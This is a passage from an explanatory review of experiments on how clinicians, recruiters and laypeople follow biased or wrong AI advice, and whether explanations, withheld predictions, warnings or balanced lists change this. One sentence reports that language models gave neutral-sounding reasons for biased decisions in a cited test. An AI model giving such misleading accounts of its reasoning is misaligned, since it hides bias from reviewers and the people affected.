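It matters which explanation is right, because a flag that people ignore can't help them when the model is correct. Non-experts didn't significantly follow the unbiased model's flags either (odds ratio 1.18). Clinicians did (1.57) while ignoring the biased model's flags, which is what an employer would want from a reviewer. But the difference between those two results is borderline, and the researchers suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased model because it recommended calling the police so often. Reviewers wouldn't have that clue with a hiring tool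 that shortlisted the usual number of people but too many from one group.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) has a formula that separates following less advice from choosing better which advice to follow. Suppose a person answers a two-way question alone, sees the AI's answer and can switch. The person is right with probability $p_H$ and the AI with probability $p_{AI}$, independently. HR is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it is right. FAR is how often they switch when they were right and it is wrong. Their final accuracy is:

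$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-\text{FAR}) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,\text{HR}$$

If people can't tell good advice from bad, the two switching rates are equal. Calling that rate *r*, the formula simplifies to the weight-of-advice calculation, with *r* as the weight:

$$p_H + r\,(p_{AI} - p_H)$$

Advice then helps only if the AI is more accurate than the person. Making the advice less persuasive lowers *r*, which reduces the harm from a bad tool and the benefit from a good one in the same proportion. A format can do better than that only if it widens the gap between HR and FAR.

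The way advice is presented can change how often people switch to both right and wrong answers. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, an AI always argued for the answer participants hadn't chosen, and some participants saw it presented in a warmer, more socially understanding way. The warmer presentation raised switching to right answers from 26.3% to 39.4% and switching to wrong ones from 24.2% to 32.3%. About 64% of first answers were right. If that share was the same in both groups, the extra good and bad switches nearly cancelled out, and final accuracy was about 58% in both.

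### Heat maps on chest X-rays

Explanations are supposed to widen that gap by showing people when a model's reasoning is poor. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

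Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model's help and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a case in which the biased model highlighted bones, which reveal age, even though pneumonia would be in the lungs.

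Clinicians got 73.0% of diagnoses right on their own. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased models, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps might have slightly increased the harm or removed more than half of it. The study gives no good reason to rely on them, though it doesn't prove that they are useless.

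Sarah Jabbour, the first author, told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A coloured collarbone is informative only to someone who realises that the model is using it to estimate age. Other medical evidence suggests that heat maps add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighting raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

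### Hiding the advice that is probably wrong

A tool could instead withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to identify the model's mistakes, which no real tool could do, and replaced each one with the message "the model defers to you".

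On the diagnoses the model had got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time with no AI, 50% when they saw the mistaken prediction and 55% when the tool withheld it. The difference between 55% and 62% was not significant, but the kinds of mistake differed. When the prediction was withheld, unnecessary treatment returned to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed high, at 42% compared with 31% without AI. Clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this.

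Recruiters might interpret a withheld score the same way. If a tool withheld scores for candidates with unusual careers, and those candidates came disproportionately from one group, a message meant to be neutral could lead to fewer interviews for that group. The problem might shrink with experience, since clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed only slightly more treatments than usual. However, they were also more likely to be physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

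### Highlighted words in biographies

The medical experiments measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether an explanation makes decisions fairer between groups. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) measured both accuracy and fairness in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. The biographies came from the collection that Peng and colleagues used for their surgeons and paralegals.

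The researchers trained two models. One could use only job-related words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other could use only words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". They picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so all participants saw the same recommendations. A third of participants saw no explanation, a third saw the job-related words highlighted and a third saw the gendered words highlighted.

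The AI was right about eight biographies and wrong about six. It followed the stereotype in all six mistakes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these differences were not significant. But the highlights changed which recommendations people rejected. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered highlights than job-related ones.

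The extra overrides went against the stereotype. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers, but only 22% of the male professors. This gap of about 19 points fell to 9.7 points with gendered highlights but widened with job-related highlights, because the error rate fell much more for male professors than for female professors.

### Fairer results without better judgment

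The gap could narrow without any gain in accuracy because participants exchanged one kind of mistake for another. Suppose the tool labels six women as teachers, but three are really professors. A participant who distrusts the tool overrides two of the six labels at random. On average, one override corrects a professor's label and the other mislabels a real teacher as a professor. The number of mistakes stays the same, but fewer female professors are mislabeled as teachers, and the mistakes about women become more like the mistakes about men.

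Schoeffer and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Gendered highlights made people more likely to override the label "teacher" for a woman, whether or not the label was correct. Statistical support for the details is uneven, since the rise in correct overrides for women was only marginally significant (p = .083).

Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the purpose of the review. An employer worried about equal treatment might accept random overrides. But they did no harm to accuracy only because half of the AI's "teacher" labels for women in those six biographies were wrong. If a tool were right nine times out of ten, random overrides would mostly replace correct answers with mistakes.

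People's sense of fairness was also a poor guide to when they should override the AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its fairness at 3.53 when they saw job-related highlights and 2.54 when they saw gendered ones, although its recommendations were the same. Those who rated it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who rated it fairest, but the balance between good and bad overrides was the same however fair people thought it was.

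A vendor could therefore make a biased tool look fair by highlighting only the words that seem acceptable to rely on. The highlights in this experiment at least reflected how each model worked, unlike the neutral-sounding reasons that language models gave for biased decisions in Karvonen and Marks's test.

An explanation might do better if it described the tool's bias instead of the words the tool used. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations designed to reveal racial bias in an AI's parole recommendations. People who saw them made significantly fairer decisions on several measures. The reason is unclear, because the explanations contained nothing that would have helped participants decide. They may have reminded participants to watch for discrimination, in which case a plain warning might work as well.

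### Explanations in resume screening

In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) studied the question in hiring. Across five experiments, 1,403 students and human resources employees judged whether applicants were suitable to head quality management at a car company. They checked 16 resumes against a list of criteria, which half of the applicants met. A fictional tool, AI-Hire, gave advice that was right 75% of the time.

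Three of the experiments tested explanations on a total of 791 students. Two used heat maps that shaded the words important to the tool's recommendation. Students had 60 seconds per resume in one of these and unlimited time in the other. The third experiment used bar charts showing how far the applicant met each criterion. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Explanation tested | No advice | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | When advice was right | When advice was wrong |
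|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps, 60 seconds | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Heat maps, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Bar charts | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

(The last two columns combine people who saw explanations with those who didn't.)

Wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy by about ten points, and neither kind of explanation significantly reduced this loss. The heat maps didn't help even when participants had unlimited time. People given wrong advice were more confident in their decisions when it came with a bar chart. The explanation experiments didn't include professionals, but in an earlier experiment, 242 human resources employees were also less accurate with wrong advice (55.9%) than without advice (68.2%).

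Still, the students followed wrong advice much less closely than participants in the University of Washington experiment did. They would have made the same mistake about 28% of the time on their own, and made it about 38% of the time with wrong advice. That gives the advice a weight of roughly 0.14, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 for severe bias in Washington. The students had explicit criteria to check and could approve any number of applicants, whereas the Washington participants were choosing among near-equals. The two tasks were very different, but the comparison suggests that clear requirements may protect against bad advice better than explanations do.

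Cecil and colleagues distributed the wrong advice at random, so no group suffered more than another. Suppose instead that a tool rejected every qualified woman and approved every qualified man, and that recruiters using it were as accurate as the students in the study. The recruiters would approve about 61% to 63% of the qualified women and 77% to 78% of the qualified men. That is an impact ratio of about .8, which is around the warning threshold. This estimate assumes that the students were equally accurate with suitable and unsuitable applicants.

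### From emergency calls to shortlists

The green ticks and red crosses in the Washington experiment were prescriptive, as is a label such as "reject". The closest equivalent to the emergency flag would be a specific statement that the recruiter can check, such as "no nursing licence found". The emergency-call results suggest that recruiters might follow biased advice less in that form. But none of the hiring experiments described here compared the two forms, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect in hiring.

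A person answering a crisis call can ignore a flag and send medical help to one man without taking a place from another. A recruiter with 100 applicants for 20 places has to reject 80 people and needs some basis for choosing them. If the tool flags mostly women, the recruiter could use the flags as that basis, even though nobody has told the recruiter to reject anyone.

Scores are harder to classify. Adam and colleagues consider a risk score similar to a flag because it describes a likelihood without recommending anything, but they note that some courts tie scores to particular decisions about releasing defendants before trial. A cut-off in recruiting software also ties scores to decisions, so an employer that rewords the labels but keeps the cut-off keeps the most prescriptive part of the tool.

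Employers could also change when recruiters see the advice. *Beyond AI advice* reports higher accuracy when people and an AI judge separately and a rule combines their answers. In hiring, recruiters would rate resumes before seeing any scores. This would keep the tool from influencing their ratings, but its bias would still affect the combined result. But in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, recruiters produced the fairest lists when they looked through the AI's recommended candidates first and then searched for more themselves.

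## Recruiters and a gender-skewed recommender at Denmark's largest job portal

Most of the hiring experiments so far had laypeople use an AI's recommendations for less than an hour. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* studies professionals doing their ordinary work. Mesut Kaya, who works for the Danish job portal Jobindex, and Toine Bogers analysed 27 months of records from recruiters who could use or ignore an AI-generated list of candidates that contained relatively few women.

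The recruiters contacted a more even mix of women and men than the AI would have. Kaya and Bogers also conclude that looking at the AI's list first made the recruiters' selections fairer, but their data support this conclusion much less strongly than the first. Evidence from other workplaces is mixed, and at one Swedish company, human review seems to have made a balanced AI list less diverse.

### A list of 100 names

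When Jobindex takes on a vacancy, one of its recruiters searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts people who might suit the job, usually 15 to 25 of them. In 2023 the company added a model that compares the job advertisement with each CV and predicts how well they match. Recruiters now see the 100 best matches before they start searching, but they can skip this list and use only the search tool, which has no AI features.

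The records run from April 2023 to July 2025 and cover 58,765 jobs and about 1.35 million contacts. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695. On average, they viewed 106 CVs and contacted 23 people per job.

The search results hide each candidate's name, photo, date of birth and gender. In September 2021, Jobindex removed names and photos so that recruiters wouldn't take gender into account, and it stopped asking new users for their gender. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. They gave each name its most common gender among about 600,000 people whose gender Jobindex knew. In a test, this method assigned a gender to 94.5% of people and was almost always right. The main patterns were the same when the researchers used only self-reported genders.

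### Measuring the balance

The researchers measured fairness with a ratio called conditional demographic parity:

$$\text{parity ratio} = \frac{\text{share of women selected}}{\text{share of men selected}}$$

If recruiters contact 8% of the women and 10% of the men, the ratio is .80. This ratio equals the impact ratio when men have the higher contact rate, but it is above 1 when women do.

"Conditional" means that the comparison covers only a chosen pool, such as people qualified for the job. But in the main analysis the pool is everyone whose CV was online that month, so the ratio isn't adjusted for which jobs Jobindex was filling. Men make up 81% of the electricians in the database, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated every electrician equally.

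The mix of vacancies is probably not the whole explanation, because women were less likely than men to be contacted in 85% of the 87 job categories. The ratio was .59 for electricians and .73 for childcare, where women are a majority. It was 1.39 for executives and board members, one of the most male-dominated categories. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be compensating for the gender imbalance in some fields, but women were less likely than men to be contacted in nine of the ten most male-dominated categories.

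### What recruiters did with the list

To represent the AI working alone, the researchers took as many names from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted for that job, so if a recruiter contacted 20 people, the researchers used the AI's top 20. The last column of the table converts each ratio into women's share of the people selected, assuming equal numbers of women and men in the database.

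| Group of candidates | Number of jobs | Parity ratio | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's top picks | 58,765 | .699 | 41% |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | .813 | 45% |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 37,070 | .791 | 44% |
| Contacted from later searches by recruiters who used the list | 37,070 | .876 | 47% |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who used the list | 37,070 | .854 | 46% |

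The differences are modest for any one job, but they add up over tens of thousands of jobs. For a job with 23 contacts, the recruiters' combined selection includes about one more woman than the AI's top picks.

The people recruiters contacted from the list were more gender-balanced than the AI's top picks (.791 against .699). The recruiters closed about 30% of the gap between the AI's picks and equal rates, and about 80% of the gap between the AI's picks and recruiters' results without the list. The people they contacted from the list were still slightly less balanced than those contacted through unaided searching.

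Some of that correction may have required no judgment. The combined ratio of .854 is about a quarter of the way from the later searches' ratio (.876) to the list's (.791), which implies that about a quarter of the people contacted, or six out of 23, came from the list. The AI's higher-ranked candidates were more balanced than its full list of 100, so a recruiter who simply took the first six names might have ended up with a better ratio than the AI's top 23 had.

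The best evidence that recruiters improved on the AI comes from the 37,070 jobs where they used the list. For those jobs, the ratio was .710 among the AI's top picks and .854 among the people recruiters contacted. Both figures cover the same jobs and the same number of candidates per job, so a different mix of vacancies can't explain the gap. An employer that let this AI contact people automatically would reach relatively fewer women than recruiters did.

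### Did looking at the list make recruiters fairer?

Kaya and Bogers call recruiter and AI together "more than the sum of its parts", because recruiters who used the list averaged .854 and those who skipped it averaged .813. (The paper's text gives this gap as .063, but the two averages differ by .041.) Kaya and Bogers suggest that going through the list influenced recruiters' later searches.

But the recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for, partly based on the job's industry and how hard it seemed. If they tended to skip the list for jobs in male-dominated fields, the jobs where they used it would have higher ratios even if the list had no effect.

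The AI's recommendations provide a check on this because the model made a list for every job, whether or not anyone looked at it. Its top picks had a ratio of .710 in the jobs where recruiters used the list and .699 across all jobs. Weighted by the number of jobs, these figures imply a ratio of about .68 in the jobs where recruiters didn't use the list.

| | Recruiter used the list | Recruiter skipped the list |
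|---|---|---|
| AI's top picks | .710 | about .68 |
| People contacted | .854 | .813 |
| Difference | .144 | about .13 |

Recruiters improved on the AI by nearly the same amount whether or not they had seen its list. The ratio in the AI's picks differed by about .03 between the two sets of jobs, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the .041 gap. The remaining .01 is smaller than the margins of error. This check assumes that the kind of job affects the AI's ratio and the recruiters' equally, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the apparent benefit of combining recruiter and AI came mostly from the choice of jobs.

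The figures for CVs viewed are consistent with that. The ratio among the CVs recruiters saw was .754 in searches after using the list, compared with .687 in searches by recruiters who had skipped it. This gap is about as large as the gap in whom they contacted, so it arose because their searches returned more women, not because recruiters became more favourable to women when choosing among the CVs in front of them. They may have searched differently after seeing the list, or the jobs may have been different.

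Another possibility is that the list had already supplied some of the suitable men, leaving relatively more women for later searches. This could help explain the high ratio for those searches, but not why the combined set was also more balanced than the unaided one. If a recruiter would contact the same 23 people with or without the AI, the overall ratio would stay the same. Even for later searches, the effect would be small. If six of the 23 came from the list at its ratio of .791, the ratio among the other 17 would rise only from .813 to about .82, well short of .876.

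The search results showed no names or photos, so recruiters couldn't have used them to pick women, although a CV may still reveal gender through its wording or the person's memberships. Recruiters probably made any corrections without seeing how many women were on the list. The result is therefore little evidence of how they would respond to a skewed list with names showing.

### More scrutiny, or different jobs?

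Kaya and Bogers believe recruiters became fairer as they examined candidates more closely. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was .687 for CVs viewed, .693 for CVs opened and .813 for people contacted. The ratio rose similarly when recruiters used the list.

The published figures can't rule out a simpler explanation. The researchers added up all the CVs viewed in a month before calculating the ratio, so jobs that required more searching counted for more. Suppose a recruiter views 200 mostly male CVs for an engineering job and contacts 15 people, then views 60 mostly female CVs for an office job and contacts 25. The engineering job accounts for most of the CVs viewed but only 15 of the 40 people contacted. The ratio would therefore rise between the two stages even if the recruiter chose women and men at equal rates for each job. Calculating the change separately for each job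 would show how much of the rise came from closer scrutiny.

The ratios also improved over the 27 months in the jobs where recruiters used the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that this happened because recruiters learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's recommendations for those jobs became more balanced too, although Jobindex never retrained the model. What recruiters learned wouldn't change the model's recommendations for a given job, so at least some of the trend probably came from changes in the database or in which jobs recruiters used the list for.

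Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, so retraining a few people would probably have achieved little. Contacting a more balanced set of candidates didn't reduce the share who responded positively, and the correlation between the two was slightly positive (r = .067). Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hired, so it's unclear whether the extra women contacted got jobs.

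### Why these recruiters followed the AI less closely

Participants in the University of Washington experiment followed moderately biased recommendations almost completely. At Jobindex, the list seems to have had almost no influence on the gender balance of the people recruiters contacted, after accounting for differences between jobs. Several differences between the settings could explain the contrast.

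The Washington participants had to choose three of five candidates, but Jobindex recruiters could search the whole database, and about three-quarters of the people they contacted came from their own searches. They could also add a woman without removing a man, as long as they stayed within the usual 15 to 25 contacts. Contacting a doubtful candidate is a small commitment compared with giving them one of three interviews.

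Jobindex recruiters contacted 23 people from a list of 100 names, so they did most of the choosing themselves, which a tick or a cross doesn't allow. The list was also much less biased than the severely biased recommendations in the Washington study.

Professional experience may have helped too. Jobindex recruiters used the same tool for months and could see how the candidates they contacted responded, so they could have learned when its suggestions were poor. But no one has tested which of these differences matters most. An employer that gives experienced recruiters a short AI-made list and no search tool would be closer to the Washington setup.

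### When the scores are more balanced than the evaluators

At Jobindex, the AI was more skewed than the people using it. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) studied a case where the people were more skewed than the AI. They advertised a real job for a web developer in the US and had a commercial AI tool score applicants' written interview answers. The tool gave women and men similar scores, with an average of 32 out of 100 for women and 30 for men.

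The researchers then asked 507 people in the technology industry, most with hiring experience, to rate four applicants each. The ratings helped decide who would advance. Some evaluators saw the applicants' first names, some saw names and AI scores, and some saw neither.

| What evaluators saw | Men's average rating minus women's |
|---|---|
| Names only | 2.9 points |
| Names and AI scores | 1.1 points |
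| No names and no AI scores | No significant difference |

Evaluators who saw only names rated women 2.9 points lower than men (p = .03). With AI scores, the gap was 1.1 points and no longer significant. But the reduction in the gap was not significant on average (p = .22), only at the 90th percentile of ratings (p = .02). The top of the scale matters most if an employer interviews only a few people, but the overall evidence is weaker than the paper's statement that AI scores close the gap.

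Evaluators' average rating fell from 73 to 56 when they saw the tool's much lower scores, which implies that they gave those scores a weight of about 0.4. If they had only averaged their own ratings with the tool's at that weight, the gender gap would have fallen to about 0.9 points, close to the observed 1.1. The scores could therefore have reduced the gap without changing anyone's views about women.

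The reduction was concentrated among evaluators who believed that men are better at web development, about 40% of the total. They rated women 5.6 points lower than men without AI scores and 0.6 points lower with them. Participants in some earlier experiments seemed more willing to accept advice that agreed with them, so it is encouraging that these evaluators also responded to scores that didn't. But hiding the names worked at least as well, and an employer can do that without buying an AI tool.

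In a separate experiment with the same vacancy, Avery and colleagues told some of the 726 initial applicants that AI would assess their interview answers and told the others that a hiring team would. About 69% of women completed their applications when told AI would assess them, compared with 52% when told a hiring team would. For men, the figures were about 48% and 60%. An AI tool can therefore change who gets selected by changing who completes an application, before reviewers see any recommendations.

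The researchers combined the two experiments to estimate how biased a tool would have to be before women did worse than with no AI. Their estimate was a 25% bias against women, and even then women did worse only in the most selective part of the ranking. This assumes evaluators would trust a biased tool as much as a fair one. It also counts as a benefit of AI the extra female applicants, who might stop applying if they learned the tool was biased.

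A later study from the same research group also found that the AI's choices were more balanced than people's. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The share of women was over ten percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the AI's scores predicted applicants' employment success a year later at least twice as well. The recruiters didn't see the AI's scores, so the study can't show whether they would have followed them. It does show that the Jobindex result, in which recruiters were more balanced than the AI, doesn't hold everywhere.

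### A balanced list with less diverse results

Giving recruiters a balanced list doesn't guarantee a balanced outcome. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compares traditional hiring with hiring that used an algorithm, based on employment records and job applications from one of Sweden's largest food retail companies. The company had hoped to increase diversity, but diversity fell. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute the fall mainly to how people and the algorithm interacted, not to bias in the algorithm.

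Moa Bursell described what appears to be the same research in Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about the job's requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm used the results to list qualified candidates for the recruiting managers. People with non-European names appeared on the list in proportion to their numbers and had test results as good as other applicants'. The managers then rejected a disproportionate share of them, but invited women in proportion to their numbers on the list.

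This result suggests that human review doesn't always filter out bias, since the managers added a bias that the list didn't have. The finding is more surprising because managers had produced more diverse results when they controlled the whole process. Bursell suggests that they may have had their own ways of creating diversity, even if these were not strictly based on merit. For example, a manager choosing from all the applications might deliberately look for someone who speaks a language common among customers, but stop doing so once the algorithm has chosen the candidates. That example is speculative, because the data show whom managers rejected but not why.

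The comparison was also not randomised, so other changes during the company's transition to the new system could have affected who applied or whom managers invited. Still, the case shows why employers need to measure selection rates both before and after managers review an algorithm's list. Auditing only the list would have made this company's process look fair, while auditing only the final hires might have led it to blame the algorithm.

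### Better tools and less checking

Improving an AI tool can also make the people who review its output less careful. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, deciding whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

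Recruiters worked either alone or with one of three tools: one was right about 75% of the time, another about 85%, and the third was almost perfect. They knew how accurate their tool was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback before judging the 32 that counted, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 75% tool made more accurate decisions than those with the 85% tool. They spent more time on the applications and were less likely to accept the recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

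Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model. Let *P* be the probability that a candidate is good, given the AI's recommendation. The recruiter can accept the more likely answer or spend effort, at a cost *C*, to find out for certain. Checking is worthwhile only when:

$$C < P < 1-C$$

Suppose a recruiter considers the effort of checking a candidate one-tenth as bad as making a wrong decision. If the AI leaves the recruiter 80% sure that the candidate is good, the recruiter checks and gets the right answer. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 95% sure, the recruiter accepts the recommendation without checking and is wrong one time in 20, so the final decisions are less accurate with the better AI.

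In the model, checking always reveals the truth, but reading a resume rarely does. Careful recruiters might still make more mistakes than a very good tool, in which case relying on the tool would be sensible. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* suggests designing tools to keep people attentive, for instance by prompting recruiters to engage with an application before they see the recommendation. It also notes that the research doesn't recommend installing worse tools.

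The experiment measured accuracy and effort, not bias against a group. But a tool's overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups, as with the surgeons and paralegals in the experiment by Peng and colleagues. Recruiters who check a tool less because it is usually right would probably also check it less for the groups it often gets wrong.

### Feeling in control

Recruiters may also not realise how much they rely on AI. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people in the US who used generative AI for recruiting (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). Nearly all felt that they made the hiring decisions themselves and that the AI did only low-level work.

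Their descriptions of that work suggest otherwise. They used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to filter resumes and summarise interviews. One recruiter said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates whom an AI agent had approved, but still felt in control because she was responsible and had told the agent what to do. Another didn't think she needed to double-check the candidates her tool had filtered out. A third passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

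This matters for any employer that depends on its recruiters to report over-reliance on AI. A recruiter who sees filtering as clerical work may truthfully say that AI makes no hiring decisions, even though the filter has already rejected most applicants. Many interviewees also felt pressure from their companies or competitors to use AI, whereas Jobindex recruiters were free to skip the list.

Some recruiters said they relied more on gut feeling because they suspected that applicants had used AI to polish their resumes. They thought AI couldn't judge whether someone would fit a company's culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this could bring back the biases that many recruiters hoped AI would remove. The interviews can't show how often that happens, because they consist of self-reports from a small group of AI users and didn't measure whom anyone selected.

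They do suggest that AI's influence will often be harder to measure than it was at Jobindex, where the recommendations appeared in a separate list and the recruiters' own search tool had no AI. If AI has also written the job description, the scoring guide and the interview summary, an employer has no record of what its recruiters would have chosen without AI.

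## Whether people keep the bias after the AI is removed

Recruiters who have seen thousands of recommendations from a biased screening tool may keep making the same kinds of choices after their employer discovers the bias and switches the tool off. Researchers call it bias inheritance when a person repeats an AI's systematic error after the AI is removed.

Psychologists have found in laboratory tasks that people can keep an AI's bias after the AI is removed, an effect called bias inheritance. Warning people in advance seems to reduce the effect but not eliminate it. None of the experiments involved real hiring or tested whether the effect lasted beyond a single session.

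Inherited bias also matters while a tool is still in use. If recruiters pick up the tool's bias in their own judgment, and their decisions help train the next version, the bias could grow with each version.

### Sorting tissue samples

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to imagine diagnosing a fictitious disease. Each tissue sample was a square of 2,500 dark and light cells, ranging from 80% dark to 80% light. Half of the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells was positive, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Everyone had to pass a short practice round first.

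Some participants saw a label, "positive" or "negative", above each sample and believed it came from an AI. The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples but wrong for all ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. None of those ten appeared near the start, so participants had time to build some trust in the AI.

The task involved no social groups. "Bias" here means a consistent error about one kind of sample, so the experiments can't show whether people would pick up a preference for men or for White candidates in the same way. Unlike in most hiring experiments, though, the samples had right answers, and people working alone nearly always found them. If people who had the AI's help made many more mistakes on those ten samples, the AI was almost certainly the cause.

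In Experiment 1, with 169 psychology students, assisted students made an average of 2.21 errors on the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.69 for unassisted students. Error counts varied a lot among the assisted students (standard deviation 3.17), so many must have made few or no errors while others followed the AI most of the time.

### Errors after the AI was gone

Experiment 2, with 199 new participants, added a second phase in which they classified 25 more samples without help. Experiment 3, with 197 people, also tested whether working alone first would protect people from the AI's errors. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) then repeated the two-phase test with 86 medical students. The table gives the error rates for the misleading kind of sample.

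| Participants | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| Medical students: AI, then alone | 35% | 26% |
| Medical students: alone throughout | 1% | 1% |

In Experiment 2, the AI raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while it was present and by 13 points after it was removed, so a little under half of its effect remained. Among the medical students, about three-quarters remained. In Experiment 3, nearly all of it remained, judging by how people performed when they worked alone first. It isn't clear why the remaining share varied so much.

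Working alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. People in that group misclassified 7% of these samples on their own and 37% once the AI began advising them, so lack of skill can't explain their later errors. Classifying forty samples gives far less experience than years of recruiting, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who learned a job before the tool arrived will resist its mistakes.

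In Experiment 3, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's advice, but noticing errors did not reliably protect people from the bias. It is more useful to know which cases the AI gets wrong than to know only that it makes mistakes.

The bias also spread to new cases. The second phase of Experiment 2 included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so these samples had no right answer. People who had worked with the AI classified 58% of them in the direction of its earlier errors, compared with 43% for people who hadn't. Among the medical students, the figures were 76% and 39%. Recruiters often face candidates who are hard to tell apart, and an inherited bias might influence those decisions most.

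People can pick up good habits from an AI too. Once the AI was removed, the medical students who had used it made slightly fewer errors on the other kinds of sample (under 1%, compared with 2%). That benefit is uncertain because the statistical test appears to treat every answer as independent, even though each student gave dozens. The gap between 26% and 1% is far too large for this problem with the test to matter.

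### Why people repeated the errors

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for why the bias persisted. People may have stopped looking closely while the AI was helping and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from its labels. They find the second more convincing for Experiment 3, because errors didn't fall as the unassisted phase went on. The bias also spread to the evenly mixed samples, which suggests that people had learned something.

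The difference matters to an employer because recruiters who had merely become inattentive might recover within a day of losing the tool, while those who had learned a wrong rule would need someone to correct it.

Learning the wrong rule would have been understandable, because the medical students never found out whether their answers were right. Someone who sees an AI give sensible answers to most samples but call one kind of pale sample positive every time might conclude that their own judgment of those samples is wrong. Feedback would probably have corrected many of these errors. Recruiters get some feedback about the people they hire but almost none about the people they reject, so a mistaken belief about a rejected group could last for a long time.

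These experiments didn't test the paper's claim that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", because the unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one. There is a little evidence from real work. Vicente and Matute's later paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), cites a case study of clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions about a kidney condition in children and unintentionally changed how they made decisions, though one case can't show how common this is.

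### Warning people first

The 2026 paper tested whether warnings make people less likely to keep the bias after the AI is removed. A warning requires only one message at the start, whereas changing how a tool presents its advice alters what reviewers see with every case.

In the first experiment, 175 students used an AI that was wrong about one in six samples. Some read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and a third group read nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third, with 243 people, repeated that warning and added a group who read it but worked without an AI throughout.

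The table gives the error rates for the samples on which the AI was always wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two nearly equal subgroups.

| Experiment | Message | With the AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
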